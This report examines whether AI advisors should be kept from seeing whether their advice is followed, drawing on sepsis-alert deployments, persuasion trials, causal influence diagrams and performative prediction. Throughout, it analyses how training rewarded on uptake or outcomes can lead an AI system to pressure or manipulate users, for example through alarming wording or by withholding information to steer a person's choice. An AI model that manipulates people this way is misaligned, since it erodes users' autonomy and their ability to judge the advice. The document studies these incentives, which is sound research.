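# Should AI advisors be prevented from observing whether their advice is taken?

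## What it means for an advisor to see whether its advice is taken

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A program flags a patient to a nurse or proposes a portfolio to a saver, and the person follows all of the advice, part of it or none of it. Designers can choose whether the program, and the process that trains it, receive a record of what the person did. AI safety researchers worry that a system that scores better when people obey may pressure them when it should inform them. Withholding the record also has a drawback, because without it nobody can tell bad advice from ignored advice.

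Hospitals already use such systems on a large scale. Because early treatment helps, they run software that scans patient records and warns staff of likely sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and can kill within days. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the newer of two sepsis models from the records company Epic, and more than a hundred health care organizations were still using the older one.

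One such warning appeared in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, while the nurse Adam Hart was listening to an ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to take the woman to a room at once and start intravenous fluids. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that hospital protocol required a large dose immediately after a warning. Hart found a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he said that a large dose of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the warning, and he refused. A physician overheard them and ordered a more cautious treatment. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that Hart believes this spared the patient a life-threatening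 complication.

The flagging program is an *advisor*, a system that recommends, warns or predicts but leaves the decision to a person. *Uptake* is how far the person followed the advice, if at all. The *outcome* is what happened afterwards, whether or not anyone followed the advice. In this case, it is how the woman fared. *Reward* is the score that a training process adjusts the system to increase. Designers may base it on uptake, on outcome, or on neither.

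Even in this single case, it is hard to say whether the advice was taken, because that depends on what counts as the advice. Hart took it if it was "check this woman for sepsis now", but if it was "give fluids fast", he refused it and the physician backed him.

### Uptake and its lookalikes

Whether advice is taken is usually a matter of degree. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their choices. Of the participants, 81% did so, and nearly all of those moved toward the portfolio they had seen, on average about halfway. Across the whole group, the final choices reflected about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. A log that recorded only "accepted" or "rejected"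 would not have shown how far participants moved.

In the same experiment, two quite different recommended portfolios, built from identical product information, each drew participants toward it. The portfolio participants saw affected how much risk they took on, with no detectable difference in return per unit of risk. A record of uptake would therefore have counted both recommendations as successful without showing which was better.

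*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, followed a sepsis alert she thought was wrong. Her compliance therefore did not mean that she agreed with the alert. She drew the patient's blood as prompted, and the test came back negative. One negative test does not show that the alert was badly designed, since designers of sepsis alarms accept many false positives in order to miss fewer cases.

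User approval is also different from whether advice is taken. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 clinicians who worked with TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins. All of them preferred it to the cruder alert it had replaced. But the physicians distinguished between an alert that made them consider another diagnosis and one that swayed them, and they said they followed their own judgment when they disagreed with the system. A satisfaction survey would have shown strong approval without showing how often the alerts changed anyone's decision.

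Another signal is engagement, meaning that the user opened the alert, clicked on it or answered it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied a warning program called COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego. Nurses closed only about 6% of its alerts without choosing a reply, so engagement was nearly total. The reply closest to uptake, a promise to notify the physician immediately, made up a little over half of the responses, but it doesn't confirm that the nurse then spoke to a doctor.

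Patients whose nurses gave that reply were also treated sooner. In the statistical model of Boussina and colleagues, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics for an 80-year-old man with a given set of illnesses was 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify the physician and 14.5 hours if she answered that she suspected no infection. The gap may reflect how ill the patients looked rather than the benefit of heeding the alert. Nurses presumably chose their replies partly by how ill the patient looked, and doctors treat patients who look ill sooner in any case. Adjusting for age, sex and recorded illness may not remove that effect.

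### Three routes by which uptake reaches a system

COMPOSER calculates a risk score every hour from laboratory results, vital signs, medical history and current medicines. When the score is above a threshold and a nurse opens the patient's chart, an alert appears with the main reasons for it. The alert then stays silent for eight hours if the nurse answers "no infection suspected", and for twelve hours after either of the other answers. It stops appearing once staff have begun the standard package of sepsis treatment. The system therefore receives information about uptake as an *input while it is advising*. This input goes to the alerting software around the neural network, and Boussina and colleagues do not list the nurse's reply among the inputs to the network itself. A chatbot gets the same kind of input when a user types "I did what you said", or when its memory holds notes from an earlier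 conversation.

This route can be quite benign, because an advisor that takes uptake into account can make fewer needless requests than one that ignores it. One physician interviewed by Henry and colleagues complained that the hospital's previous alert had called for the same blood test every time the chart was opened, even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

Uptake can also serve as a *training signal*, and the method of training matters. Supervised learning uses past cases with the right answers attached, such as old patient records marked "sepsis" or "no sepsis", and adjusts the model to bring its answers closer to the marked ones. This method assumes that the cases come from a fixed source. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) explain in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that deployment breaks this assumption, because people act on the model's predictions and their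 actions alter the records on which the next version trains. Reinforcement learning does not use marked answers. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes the actions that brought high rewards more frequent. The reward can measure anything that someone can count.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports a six-month trial in which 29 people with type 2 diabetes got daily text messages and 31 others got none. Electronic caps on everyone's pill bottles logged each dose. An algorithm chose the content of each message, and its reward depended on whether the patient took the medicine. Patients who got the messages took 74.3% of their medication on average, against 67.7% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap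 was 13.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1, so the true effect could be slight or large.

This algorithm received data on whether people took its advice, was rewarded when they did, and could influence their choice through its messages. A system can have some of these properties without the others. COMPOSER, as the San Diego hospitals ran it, had the first and third. A reply silenced the alert, and an alert could move a nurse to act, but no training process rewarded the model for the nurses' compliance. By contrast, if a company rewards a chatbot during training for suggestions that users accept, the finished chatbot may still be shaped by that reward even if it receives no report of what its current user does.

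The last way uptake can affect advice is through the system's operators, who look at uptake and choose between versions of the system, even if the software never changes its own behavior. Clinicians told the TREWS developers that they wanted to confirm a warning at the bedside, so the developers made the system hold its alerts until a sign of organ dysfunction had appeared. Henry and colleagues think the delay probably helped clinicians accept the system, and they warn that doctors may reject predictions that come too early to check. The delay may well have been the right choice for a busy ward, but it shows that the prospect of being ignored can change the timing of advice even when nothing in the training rewards uptake.

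Blinding means hiding from the advisor, or from its training process, whether its advice was taken, and it has to block each route for that information separately. If the San Diego team had deleted every nurse's reply from any data used to retrain COMPOSER, the alert would still have stopped for twelve hours after a nurse promised to call the doctor, and the team could still have consulted its chart of replies when revising the alert. If the team had also hidden the replies from the running program, the list of current medicines would still have shown that someone had started antibiotics.

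This last kind of leak has already distorted a widely used product. Epic's older sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues count among the likely reasons for its poor performance. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) cites a reported detection rate of 87% that fell to 63% when testers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. He writes that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". Most of that suspicion presumably did not come from the alerts. But the record doesn't distinguish antibiotic orders prompted by an alert from any others, and the model recalculated its score every fifteen minutes, so its alerts could have influenced its later scores.

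Even a training process that receives outcomes but no replies gets some information about whether advice was taken. Boussina and colleagues counted a patient as septic if there was organ dysfunction along with a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and they dated the onset from the doctor's suspicion of infection. A doctor who heeds an alert by ordering the culture and starting the drugs therefore supplies part of the evidence that the alert was right. The information is only partial, because a doctor who finds no infection will usually stop the antibiotics before the fourth day.

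### Steering, pressure and a nurse on the telephone

An advisor is *steering* when it scores better by changing what people do, and *learning* when it scores better by more accurately describing what they do. It is using *pressure* when it gets its advice taken more often through alarm, repetition, obstruction or social penalties, without giving better reasons. We can test both definitions on a nurse who phones a patient, asks whether he took his pills, hears that he did not, and repeats the warning she gave him at the clinic.

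Whether a clinician who phones a patient about his pills is steering him depends on how she is graded. If the clinic grades her on how many patients take their pills, the call is steering because it raises her grade by changing what he does, though most people would be glad of it. If the clinic instead grades her on how well she forecasts which patients will take their pills, she can improve by getting to know her patients, which is learning. She can also forecast that this man will take his pills and then keep phoning until he does. That is steering too, even though she is rewarded only for accuracy and not for getting patients to obey. If nobody grades her, she influences him without steering.

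If she repeats the same warning without a better reason, she applies mild pressure. If she tells him that his latest blood test has got worse, she gives him a new reason, which is not pressure. This definition also covers one innocent case, reminding a man who simply forgot, so "pressure" does not always mean wrongdoing. Her opening question does not commit her to either response. If she asks why he stopped, learns that the pills make him sick and has the doctor change the prescription, she has used her knowledge that he stopped to improve the advice.

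The diabetes trial automated something close to her phone call. Some messages stressed the harm of skipping medicine, some mentioned loved ones, and some reported the patient's own record for the past week. Lauffenburger and colleagues found the highest adherence when messages about harm, or about the patient's record, went out two days in a row. This is weak evidence that repeated warnings work, because the trial had only 29 patients and the algorithm chose which messages each one got. Although the algorithm was rewarded for uptake, it used messages about harm less and encouraging ones more as the trial went on.

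Pressure to follow advice can come from sources other than the advisor. Hart's came from a protocol and a colleague. Beebe said she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. UC Davis disputes this. It told reporters that such protocols are recommendations and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. Whichever account is right, preventing the software from seeing whether its advice was taken would not have helped the nurse.

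### Whom to blind, to what, and when

"Should the advisor see uptake?" is therefore several questions, and a designer can answer yes to one and no to the next.

- During a case, should the running system receive the user's reply, or traces of it such as a new prescription? Should it keep that knowledge for the next case?
- During training, should the process receive uptake as information, for instance to work out which outcomes followed from the advice and which from ignoring it?
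- Should uptake, or anything that rises with it, count toward the reward?
- When operators choose between versions, should they see uptake before they decide, only afterwards, or never?

A hospital could, for example, let its sepsis program register that antibiotics have started, so that the alert stops. It could also keep nurses' replies out of the reward used to train the program, and give the full record to an auditor who has no say in which version runs next.

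## The argument for blinding the advisor, premise by premise

The case for keeping uptake from an advisor has four premises.

1. When a system receives uptake, training can shape it to raise uptake.
2. Influencing people is often a cheaper way to raise uptake than giving better advice.
3. Withholding uptake removes that shaping.
4. What people lose by withholding uptake is worth less than the harm they avoid.

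A small invented example is enough to test the claims about how training shapes the advisor. Only measurement can settle the claims that blinding loses little and is worth doing, because they depend on the size of its effects.

### One recommendation, two wordings

Suppose an advisor is right 70% of the time. Following right advice is worth +1 to the user, following wrong advice is worth −1, and ignoring advice is worth 0. Plainly worded advice gives its reasons, and users can partly tell when those reasons are weak, so they follow 60% of the right advice and only 25% of the wrong advice. Alarming wording keeps users from noticing weak reasons, so they follow 80% of both.

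Under the plain wording, users follow 60% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice. Since 70% of the advice is right, uptake is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 49.5%. Following wrong advice does harm, so the net benefit per case is 0.42 − 0.075 = 0.345. The alarming wording raises uptake to 80% but lowers net benefit to 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32. Training that rewards uptake will therefore select the alarming wording and leave users slightly worse off, while training that rewards outcomes will select the plain wording.

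Rewarding uptake also weakens the advisor's reason to improve its advice. Even if the advice were always right, plain wording would bring uptake to only 60%, assuming users kept their habits. Alarming wording produces 80% uptake however good or bad the advice is.

This result favors blinding, but it changes if users who see the plain wording cannot tell good advice from bad and follow half of each. Net benefit is then 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20, far below the 0.32 that the alarming wording achieves. A training process that rewards outcomes would then select the alarming wording too, even without a record of who followed what, because it only needs to measure how users fared.

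| Presentation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Uptake | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, users can partly judge it | 60% | 25% | 49.5% | 0.345 |
| Plain, users cannot judge it | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Alarming | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.32 |
| Clearer evidence | 80% | 25% | 63.5% | 0.485 |

In any case, discerning users do little to keep outcome reward from favoring alarm. With the users in the table's first row, alarm earns more outcome reward than plain wording once the advice is right more than about 73% of the time, because the extra right advice that people follow then outweighs the extra wrong advice. An advisor that improved from 70% to 75% would cross that threshold. The bottom row shows a way to avoid this. If designers find a presentation that helps users recognize right advice without making them more gullible, it earns more outcome reward than alarm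 does, but not more uptake reward. Training on outcome reward therefore selects alarm only when it finds nothing that serves users better.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran an experiment that resembles this example. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, with written reasons for all three. Participants who saw only the overall verdict followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. Those who saw the fullest display followed 77.4% of the right advice and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice, though the difference in overriding is less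 certain because few trials contained wrong advice.

Uptake in that experiment rose from about 65% to 74%, and correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because most of the advice was right. Rewarding uptake and rewarding outcomes would both have favored the fullest display, although Mishra and colleagues found no sign that it helped people tell good advice from bad. The separate verdicts raised uptake when they agreed, even though the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If the same shifts held for an advisor that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fullest display would have led to more mistakes.

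An AI advisor can have a reason to steer the user even when its reward matches the user's own values rather than a crude measure of outcomes, as *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows. In the paper's model, a human and an AI assistant share a single reward, which the assistant has to learn. The assistant sometimes does best by leaving the human with less information than an otherwise equivalent action would. This can happen when the human picks better options more often than worse ones but still errs, and errs more when she has the full information. The assistant may then suppress some of it to make her decision easier, which steers her toward a result that is better by her own standards.

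### Tracing the path from advice to reward

Causal influence diagrams express the pattern in these examples in general form. Each diagram has a node for the system's decision, one for its reward (called *utility* in the literature), and others for whatever else matters, such as a user's opinion. An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first can change the second. Arrows into the decision represent what the system knows when it decides.

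Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to ask whether a system would gain by controlling some variable X. They call the answer an *instrumental control incentive*, "instrumental" because control of X is a tool for getting reward. The test is a thought experiment. Take the decision that the best policy would make and leave it in place, but replace X with the value it would have had under some other decision d. If the expected reward changes, and does so for every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on X:

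$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

Here U is the reward, π* is an optimal policy, o is what the system observed before deciding, and U with the subscript is the reward after the replacement.

In the wording example, with discerning users and a reward for outcomes, the best policy uses plain wording and earns 0.345. If the wording stays plain but users react as they would have to alarming wording, the reward falls to 0.32. Because their reactions change the reward, the advisor has an instrumental control incentive on what users do. If the reward instead measures how well the advisor's stated probability matched a blood sample that a nurse drew before anyone read the advice, changing users' reactions doesn't change the reward, so the advisor has no such incentive.

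Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. For an advisor, that chain runs from the advice through the user's action to the reward. The condition does not depend on whether the system observes X. In a diagram with a single decision, the system cannot observe the user's action when it chooses its advice, because the action comes after the advice and an arrow back would make a loop, which the diagrams forbid. A long conversation can fit the same scheme if one treats the system's whole strategy as the decision.

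Under the theorem, a diagram can rule out this incentive but cannot prove that a particular system has it. If the chain is missing, no choice of probabilities can create the incentive. If the chain is present, some choice of probabilities creates it, but the system's actual probabilities may not.

Any advisor rewarded for good outcomes has a stake in what people do, because advice does good only if it changes someone's behavior. That incentive is not a fault in itself, but the way the advisor changes behavior can be a concern. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Emotional users may click more predictably, so the system may gain by showing posts that provoke emotion. Their remedy is to reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then earns nothing for changing the user's opinions but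 still earns reward for finding posts the user would already like. Path-specific objectives generalize this idea. However, if the separate model learned from users whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, its predictions would include that influence.

The premise that receiving uptake allows shaping is true when a training process receives uptake and puts it in the reward. The chain in the diagram then exists, and training can select for whatever raises uptake. The premise is misleading when the running program receives uptake but nothing in the reward depends on it, because training then has no way to select for what raises it.

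The premise that withholding uptake removes the shaping is false as it stands, because training can also reward steering through outcomes, which depend partly on whether users take the advice. When users could not judge the plain wording, rewarding outcomes selected for alarming wording even with no record of uptake. The premise becomes true if "uptake" includes everything downstream of the user's decision, so that no outcome the user's action could have changed affects the reward. But the training process then can't learn from whether its advice helped anyone, which makes it much harder to argue that blinding loses little of value.

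Even the stronger kind would not guarantee calm, plain advice. Everitt and colleagues point out that the definition leaves out side effects: every optimal policy may push X in the same direction even though X does not affect the reward. A chatbot that learned to write from alarming health articles could keep alarming people even if doing so did not increase its reward.

### Seeing uptake and earning reward from it

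Seeing uptake and earning reward from it can combine in four ways, and there is a real or proposed system for each.

| | Reward depends on what users do | Reward does not depend on what users do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor sees uptake | The diabetes text-message algorithm, which earned reward when patients took their pills | COMPOSER, the sepsis alert that nurses' replies could silence but that earned no reward from them |
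| Advisor does not see uptake | A question-answering system that earns reward for accuracy, when readers act on its answers and thereby help to make them true | A counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only for answers that nobody reads |

The bottom row comes from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), which describes a respected question-answering system that predicts a company's bankruptcy within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the system receives its reward for a correct answer. It never learns who read the prediction or who sold shares, but its score depends on an event its readers can bring about. A counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by tossing a weighted coin after each question to decide whether people read the answer. If they do, the reward is zero whatever happens. The system earns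 a reward for a correct answer only when nobody reads it, so it has nothing to gain from influencing readers.

People who propose blinding advisors are often thinking of a system in the top left of the table. Hiding uptake from the running system without changing the reward moves it to the bottom left, where the incentive to influence remains. If designers instead change the reward and still let the system see uptake, it moves to the top right, where training no longer pushes it toward influence. When they can make only one of these changes, the diagrams support changing the reward.

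Seeing reactions still matters because it lets an advisor target and repeat its advice. The advisor can try plain wording first and use alarming wording only on people who did not respond, whereas a blinded advisor has to choose one wording for everyone. In the example with discerning users, 50.5% of cases remain after the plain wording. If alarming wording then persuades the user in 80% of those, total uptake reaches about 90%, more than either wording achieves alone.

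But people refused wrong advice more often than right advice, so among those who hold out, the advice is right only about 55% of the time, compared with 70% overall. On these figures, repeating it to them still raises net benefit slightly, from 0.345 to 0.389. If the advice were right less than about 65% of the time to begin with, the same repetition would do net harm.

An advisor can do this even if its training rewards never depended on uptake. Its operator may have told it to get customers to renew a subscription, or a programmer may have written a rule that repeats an alert. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes how a chatbot can adjust its tactics to what the user has just typed and, over a long conversation, persuade someone in steps too small to notice.

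Other knowledge about users seems to have a similar effect. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of people whose chatbot had seen their personal details and questionnaire answers reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose chatbot had not. Nothing in the trial rewarded the model for compliance. The chatbot was given facts about the user, not records of whether they had taken advice, and those facts may have improved the advice as well as its appeal. People who received personalized advice also reported higher well-being at follow-up than those whose advice was not personalized.

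Blinding the running system removes some of this power, but a reward that depends on users' behavior gives the system an incentive to infer what it can't observe. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends how much to eat. Its recommendations would be better if they took into account how active the user is, but the program can't observe this directly, so it uses a step counter to estimate it. Similarly, an advisor whose reward depends on compliance would gain by inferring which users are likely to comply from new prescriptions, the tone of a message, or how quickly someone came back with another question.

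### Is influence cheaper than better advice?

Causal influence diagrams cannot show whether an advisor gains more uptake from persuasiveness than from better advice for the same effort. Everitt and colleagues say that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives. The wording example cannot show it either, because its figures assume that raising alarm takes little effort. To test it, researchers would need to take one system, spend equal effort on improving its advice and on improving its persuasiveness, and compare how much each raised uptake. They would also need to show that ordinary training leads systems to persuade, a question that experiments on systems trained on user acceptance address more directly.

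Some findings do suggest that uptake can rise without better advice. In the used-car experiment, it rose by about nine percentage points although no overall verdict changed. In the British trial, 75.6% of those whose chatbot gave advice on personal matters later said they had followed it, and more than 60% said so even when the advice was high-stakes. Yet Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting gain in well-being compared with people who had chatted about hobbies. If three quarters of users follow advice that leaves them no better off than a chat about hobbies, a developer who wants more uptake has little reason to start by improving the advice. But the figures are self-reported, and 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed their chatbot's advice, so some of the reported compliance may reflect politeness or poor memory.

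*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized language models, reports contrary evidence from an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. When the justifications were bad, few people adopted the advice. In that setting, a developer who wanted people to take the advice would have had to supply better reasons.

The way advice is presented can also help people be selective about following it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting users' decisions. When the system displayed its confidence or asked users questions, they became more likely to follow its advice when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Written explanations made no significant difference. A developer who rewards uptake might still end up using the confidence display, because it increases uptake of right advice, but would lose interest if it reduced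 uptake of wrong advice by more.

On this evidence, the premise that influence is easier seems most plausible where users cannot check the advice before they act, and least plausible where they can weigh the reasons themselves. Rewarding outcomes may therefore not be enough, since outcome reward selected alarm for the users who cannot check the advice.

### The objection that people should follow good advice

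If advice is good, people lose something by ignoring it, and an advisor that gets more of them to follow it helps them. In the wording example with discerning users, users given the plain wording ignore correct advice in 28 of every 100 cases. When users cannot judge the advice, alarming wording raises their average benefit from 0.20 to 0.32. A designer who refuses on principle to use alarming wording has to explain that refusal to the users it would have helped.

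One reply appeals to autonomy. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish *rational persuasion*, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, from *manipulation*, which exploits biases or misrepresents the facts in ways that degrade a person's decision-making. They also distinguish between harm from the outcome of persuasion and harm in the process. On many philosophical accounts, the process of manipulation wrongs a person even when the outcome is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that pointing out the benefits of helpful nudges to their targets does not settle the dispute over them. Its examples of manipulative tactics include nagging and heightening a person's fears, which are close to what this report calls pressure.

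The appeal to autonomy has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to support her autonomy overall, though it would have been better to find another way. People also sign up for persuasion, as El-Sayed and colleagues note of coaching and weight-loss programs, and a patient who agrees to daily reminders about his pills has little reason to complain about getting them. The appeal to autonomy is a strong objection to an advisor that frightens people who asked only for information, but it has almost no force against one that gets its advice taken more often by explaining itself better.

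The other reply is that the benefit figure omits the harm of frightening people. When users cannot judge the advice, alarming wording yields 0.12 more benefit per case than plain wording. If the fright harms each person who gets the warning by more than that, plain wording is better. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) measured burdens of this kind for letters that compare a household's energy use with that of others. The letters did increase welfare, but the usual evaluations ignored the burdens on recipients and, by Allcott and Kessler's estimate, overstated the gain by a factor of 3.7.

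A stronger message may also move the wrong people. In online experiments, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, compared graphic health warnings on sugary drinks with an enlarged panel of nutrition facts. The graphic warnings reduced willingness to pay for the drinks more. But they worked less well on the people with the most to gain, those with poor knowledge of nutrition or weak self-control, and their effects varied more from person to person. By the study's point estimates, the graphic warnings produced less total benefit than the nutrition panel, even before counting how unpleasant people found them, so a company that judged the labels only by how much people responded would have picked the worse one. Those estimates rest on strong assumptions about who was choosing badly, and the exact figures probably won't carry over to other settings.

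The premise that blinding prevents more harm than it causes is true only if these harms outweigh the harm from good advice that people go on ignoring and faults in the advice that nobody can trace. Testing this would require running the same advisor blinded and unblinded and comparing outcomes, users' distress and uncorrected errors. The energy letters suggest that the loss from blinding could be large. Allcott and Kessler estimate that sending the letters only to suitable households would double the welfare gain, and choosing those households requires knowing how people respond.

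## Learning and steering in performative prediction

A hospital that hides from its warning system whether staff follow its warnings will usually still train the system on outcomes, and those outcomes depend on what staff did about earlier warnings. A *performative prediction* is one that influences the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak give two clinical examples with opposite effects. When a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon return to the hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps her at home, making the prediction wrong. When a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch from life-saving treatment to supportive care, and he dies as predicted.

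### Can a public prediction come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do and so becomes wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied prices. Herbert Simon replied the same year with a paper on election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the leader or the underdog. All three accepted that a public prediction changes the outcome, and asked whether some prediction would still be right after the change.

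Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, explain Simon's argument with a drawing. In a square, the horizontal axis shows the announced prediction, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the outcome that follows. Predictions that come true lie on the diagonal. The curve of outcomes starts on the left edge, where it cannot be below the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where it cannot be above it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the prediction at that point comes true. The argument needs only that outcomes respond continuously, meaning that a tiny change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

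Suppose a model reports a chance *p* that a patient will deteriorate overnight, and clinicians watch her more closely the higher *p* is. As a result, the actual chance is 0.4 − 0.6*p*, or zero if that is negative. Without a warning, 40% of such patients deteriorate. A forecast of 0.4 would therefore be accurate if clinicians never saw it, but reporting it leads to extra care that lowers the actual chance to 0.16. A forecast of 0.25 is accurate even when clinicians act on it, because the actual chance is then 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25.

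To find such a number, a forecaster has to know how people respond to the forecast, including how far they believe it, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the clinicians trusted the model half as much, so that the actual chance were 0.4 − 0.3*p*, the true public forecast would be about 0.31. Whether such a forecast exists also depends on the setting. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

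Continuity is a real restriction for alerts, because many, like those from the sepsis program COMPOSER, appear only when a score passes a threshold. Suppose staff prevent every deterioration when the score is at least 0.5, and every patient with a lower score deteriorates. No single score is then correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who chooses between scores at random can still match outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond. Such forecasts can also be found efficiently. In the threshold case, the forecaster could randomly give half the patients 0.5 and the other half a score just below it. About half of all patients would then deteriorate, as forecast, but the scores would be almost useless for judging any one patient's risk.

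### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the problem into machine learning in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for all of a model's parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the pattern of cases and outcomes that arises once people use the model with parameters θ. In the hospital example, θ is the announced number *p*, and D(*p*) is a population in which a fraction 0.4 − 0.6*p* of patients deteriorate.

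Let *z* be one record, such as a patient's details and what happened to her, and let ℓ(θ; *z*) be the *loss*, the model's error on that record. Statisticians call the average loss *risk*, which has nothing to do with a patient's risk of falling ill. The *performative risk* is the average loss over the records that the model itself brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\,\ell(\theta; z)\,]$$

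The parameters θ appear twice, once because they determine the predictions and once because they influence the data. This leads to two different ideas of a good model. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that the first one produced. It is *performatively optimal* if its performative risk is the lowest possible, when each alternative is judged on the data that the alternative would itself produce:

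$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}[\,\ell(\theta; z)\,] \qquad\qquad \theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\,\ell(\theta; z)\,]$$

In the hospital example, the stable and optimal predictions differ. The stable prediction, the one that comes true, is 0.25. The optimal prediction depends on the loss, which here is squared error, with an outcome of 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 if she does not. If *r* is the actual chance of deterioration, the expected squared error is *r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*². Since *r* = 0.4 − 0.6*p*, this equals 0.4 − 1.4*p* + 2.2*p*², which is smallest when *p* is about 0.318. The actual chance is then about 0.209. The model with the lowest expected error therefore gives clinicians a predicted risk of about 32% for these patients, although only about 21% of them will deteriorate.

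A forecast of 0.318 scores better than one of 0.25 because it makes clinicians more vigilant, which makes the event rarer. Below a chance of one half, rarer events are easier to predict. If *p* is the forecast and *r* is the actual chance, expected squared error is the sum of *r*(1 − *r*), which even a perfectly informed forecaster cannot avoid, and (*p* − *r*)², which comes from misstating the chance. At a forecast of 0.25, the unavoidable part is 0.1875 and the misstatement part is zero. At 0.318, misstatement adds 0.012, but the unavoidable part falls to 0.165, for a total of 0.177.

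### Why retraining settles down

Hospitals and companies usually handle changing data by retraining the model on recent records. In the example, a model trained on records from before any warnings predicts 0.4. After deployment the actual chance is 0.16, so the next version predicts 0.16. Clinicians then relax, and the chance rises to 0.304. The version after that predicts 0.304, which brings the chance down to 0.218. With further retraining, the swings shrink until the prediction and the actual chance both settle at 0.25.

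Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way under three conditions, each with a number attached.

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data move when the model changes. If the parameters of two models differ by a distance *d*, the data they produce differ by at most ε*d*. The distance between two sets of data is the least total movement of probability that turns one into the other.
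- The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a record changes.
- The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature of the loss. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best parameters, which pins them down firmly.

If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. The proof compares two deployed models a distance *d* apart. Their data differ by at most ε*d*, so the slopes of the loss on the two sets of data differ by at most βε*d*. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the two retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)*d* apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the models closer together, and they converge to one point.

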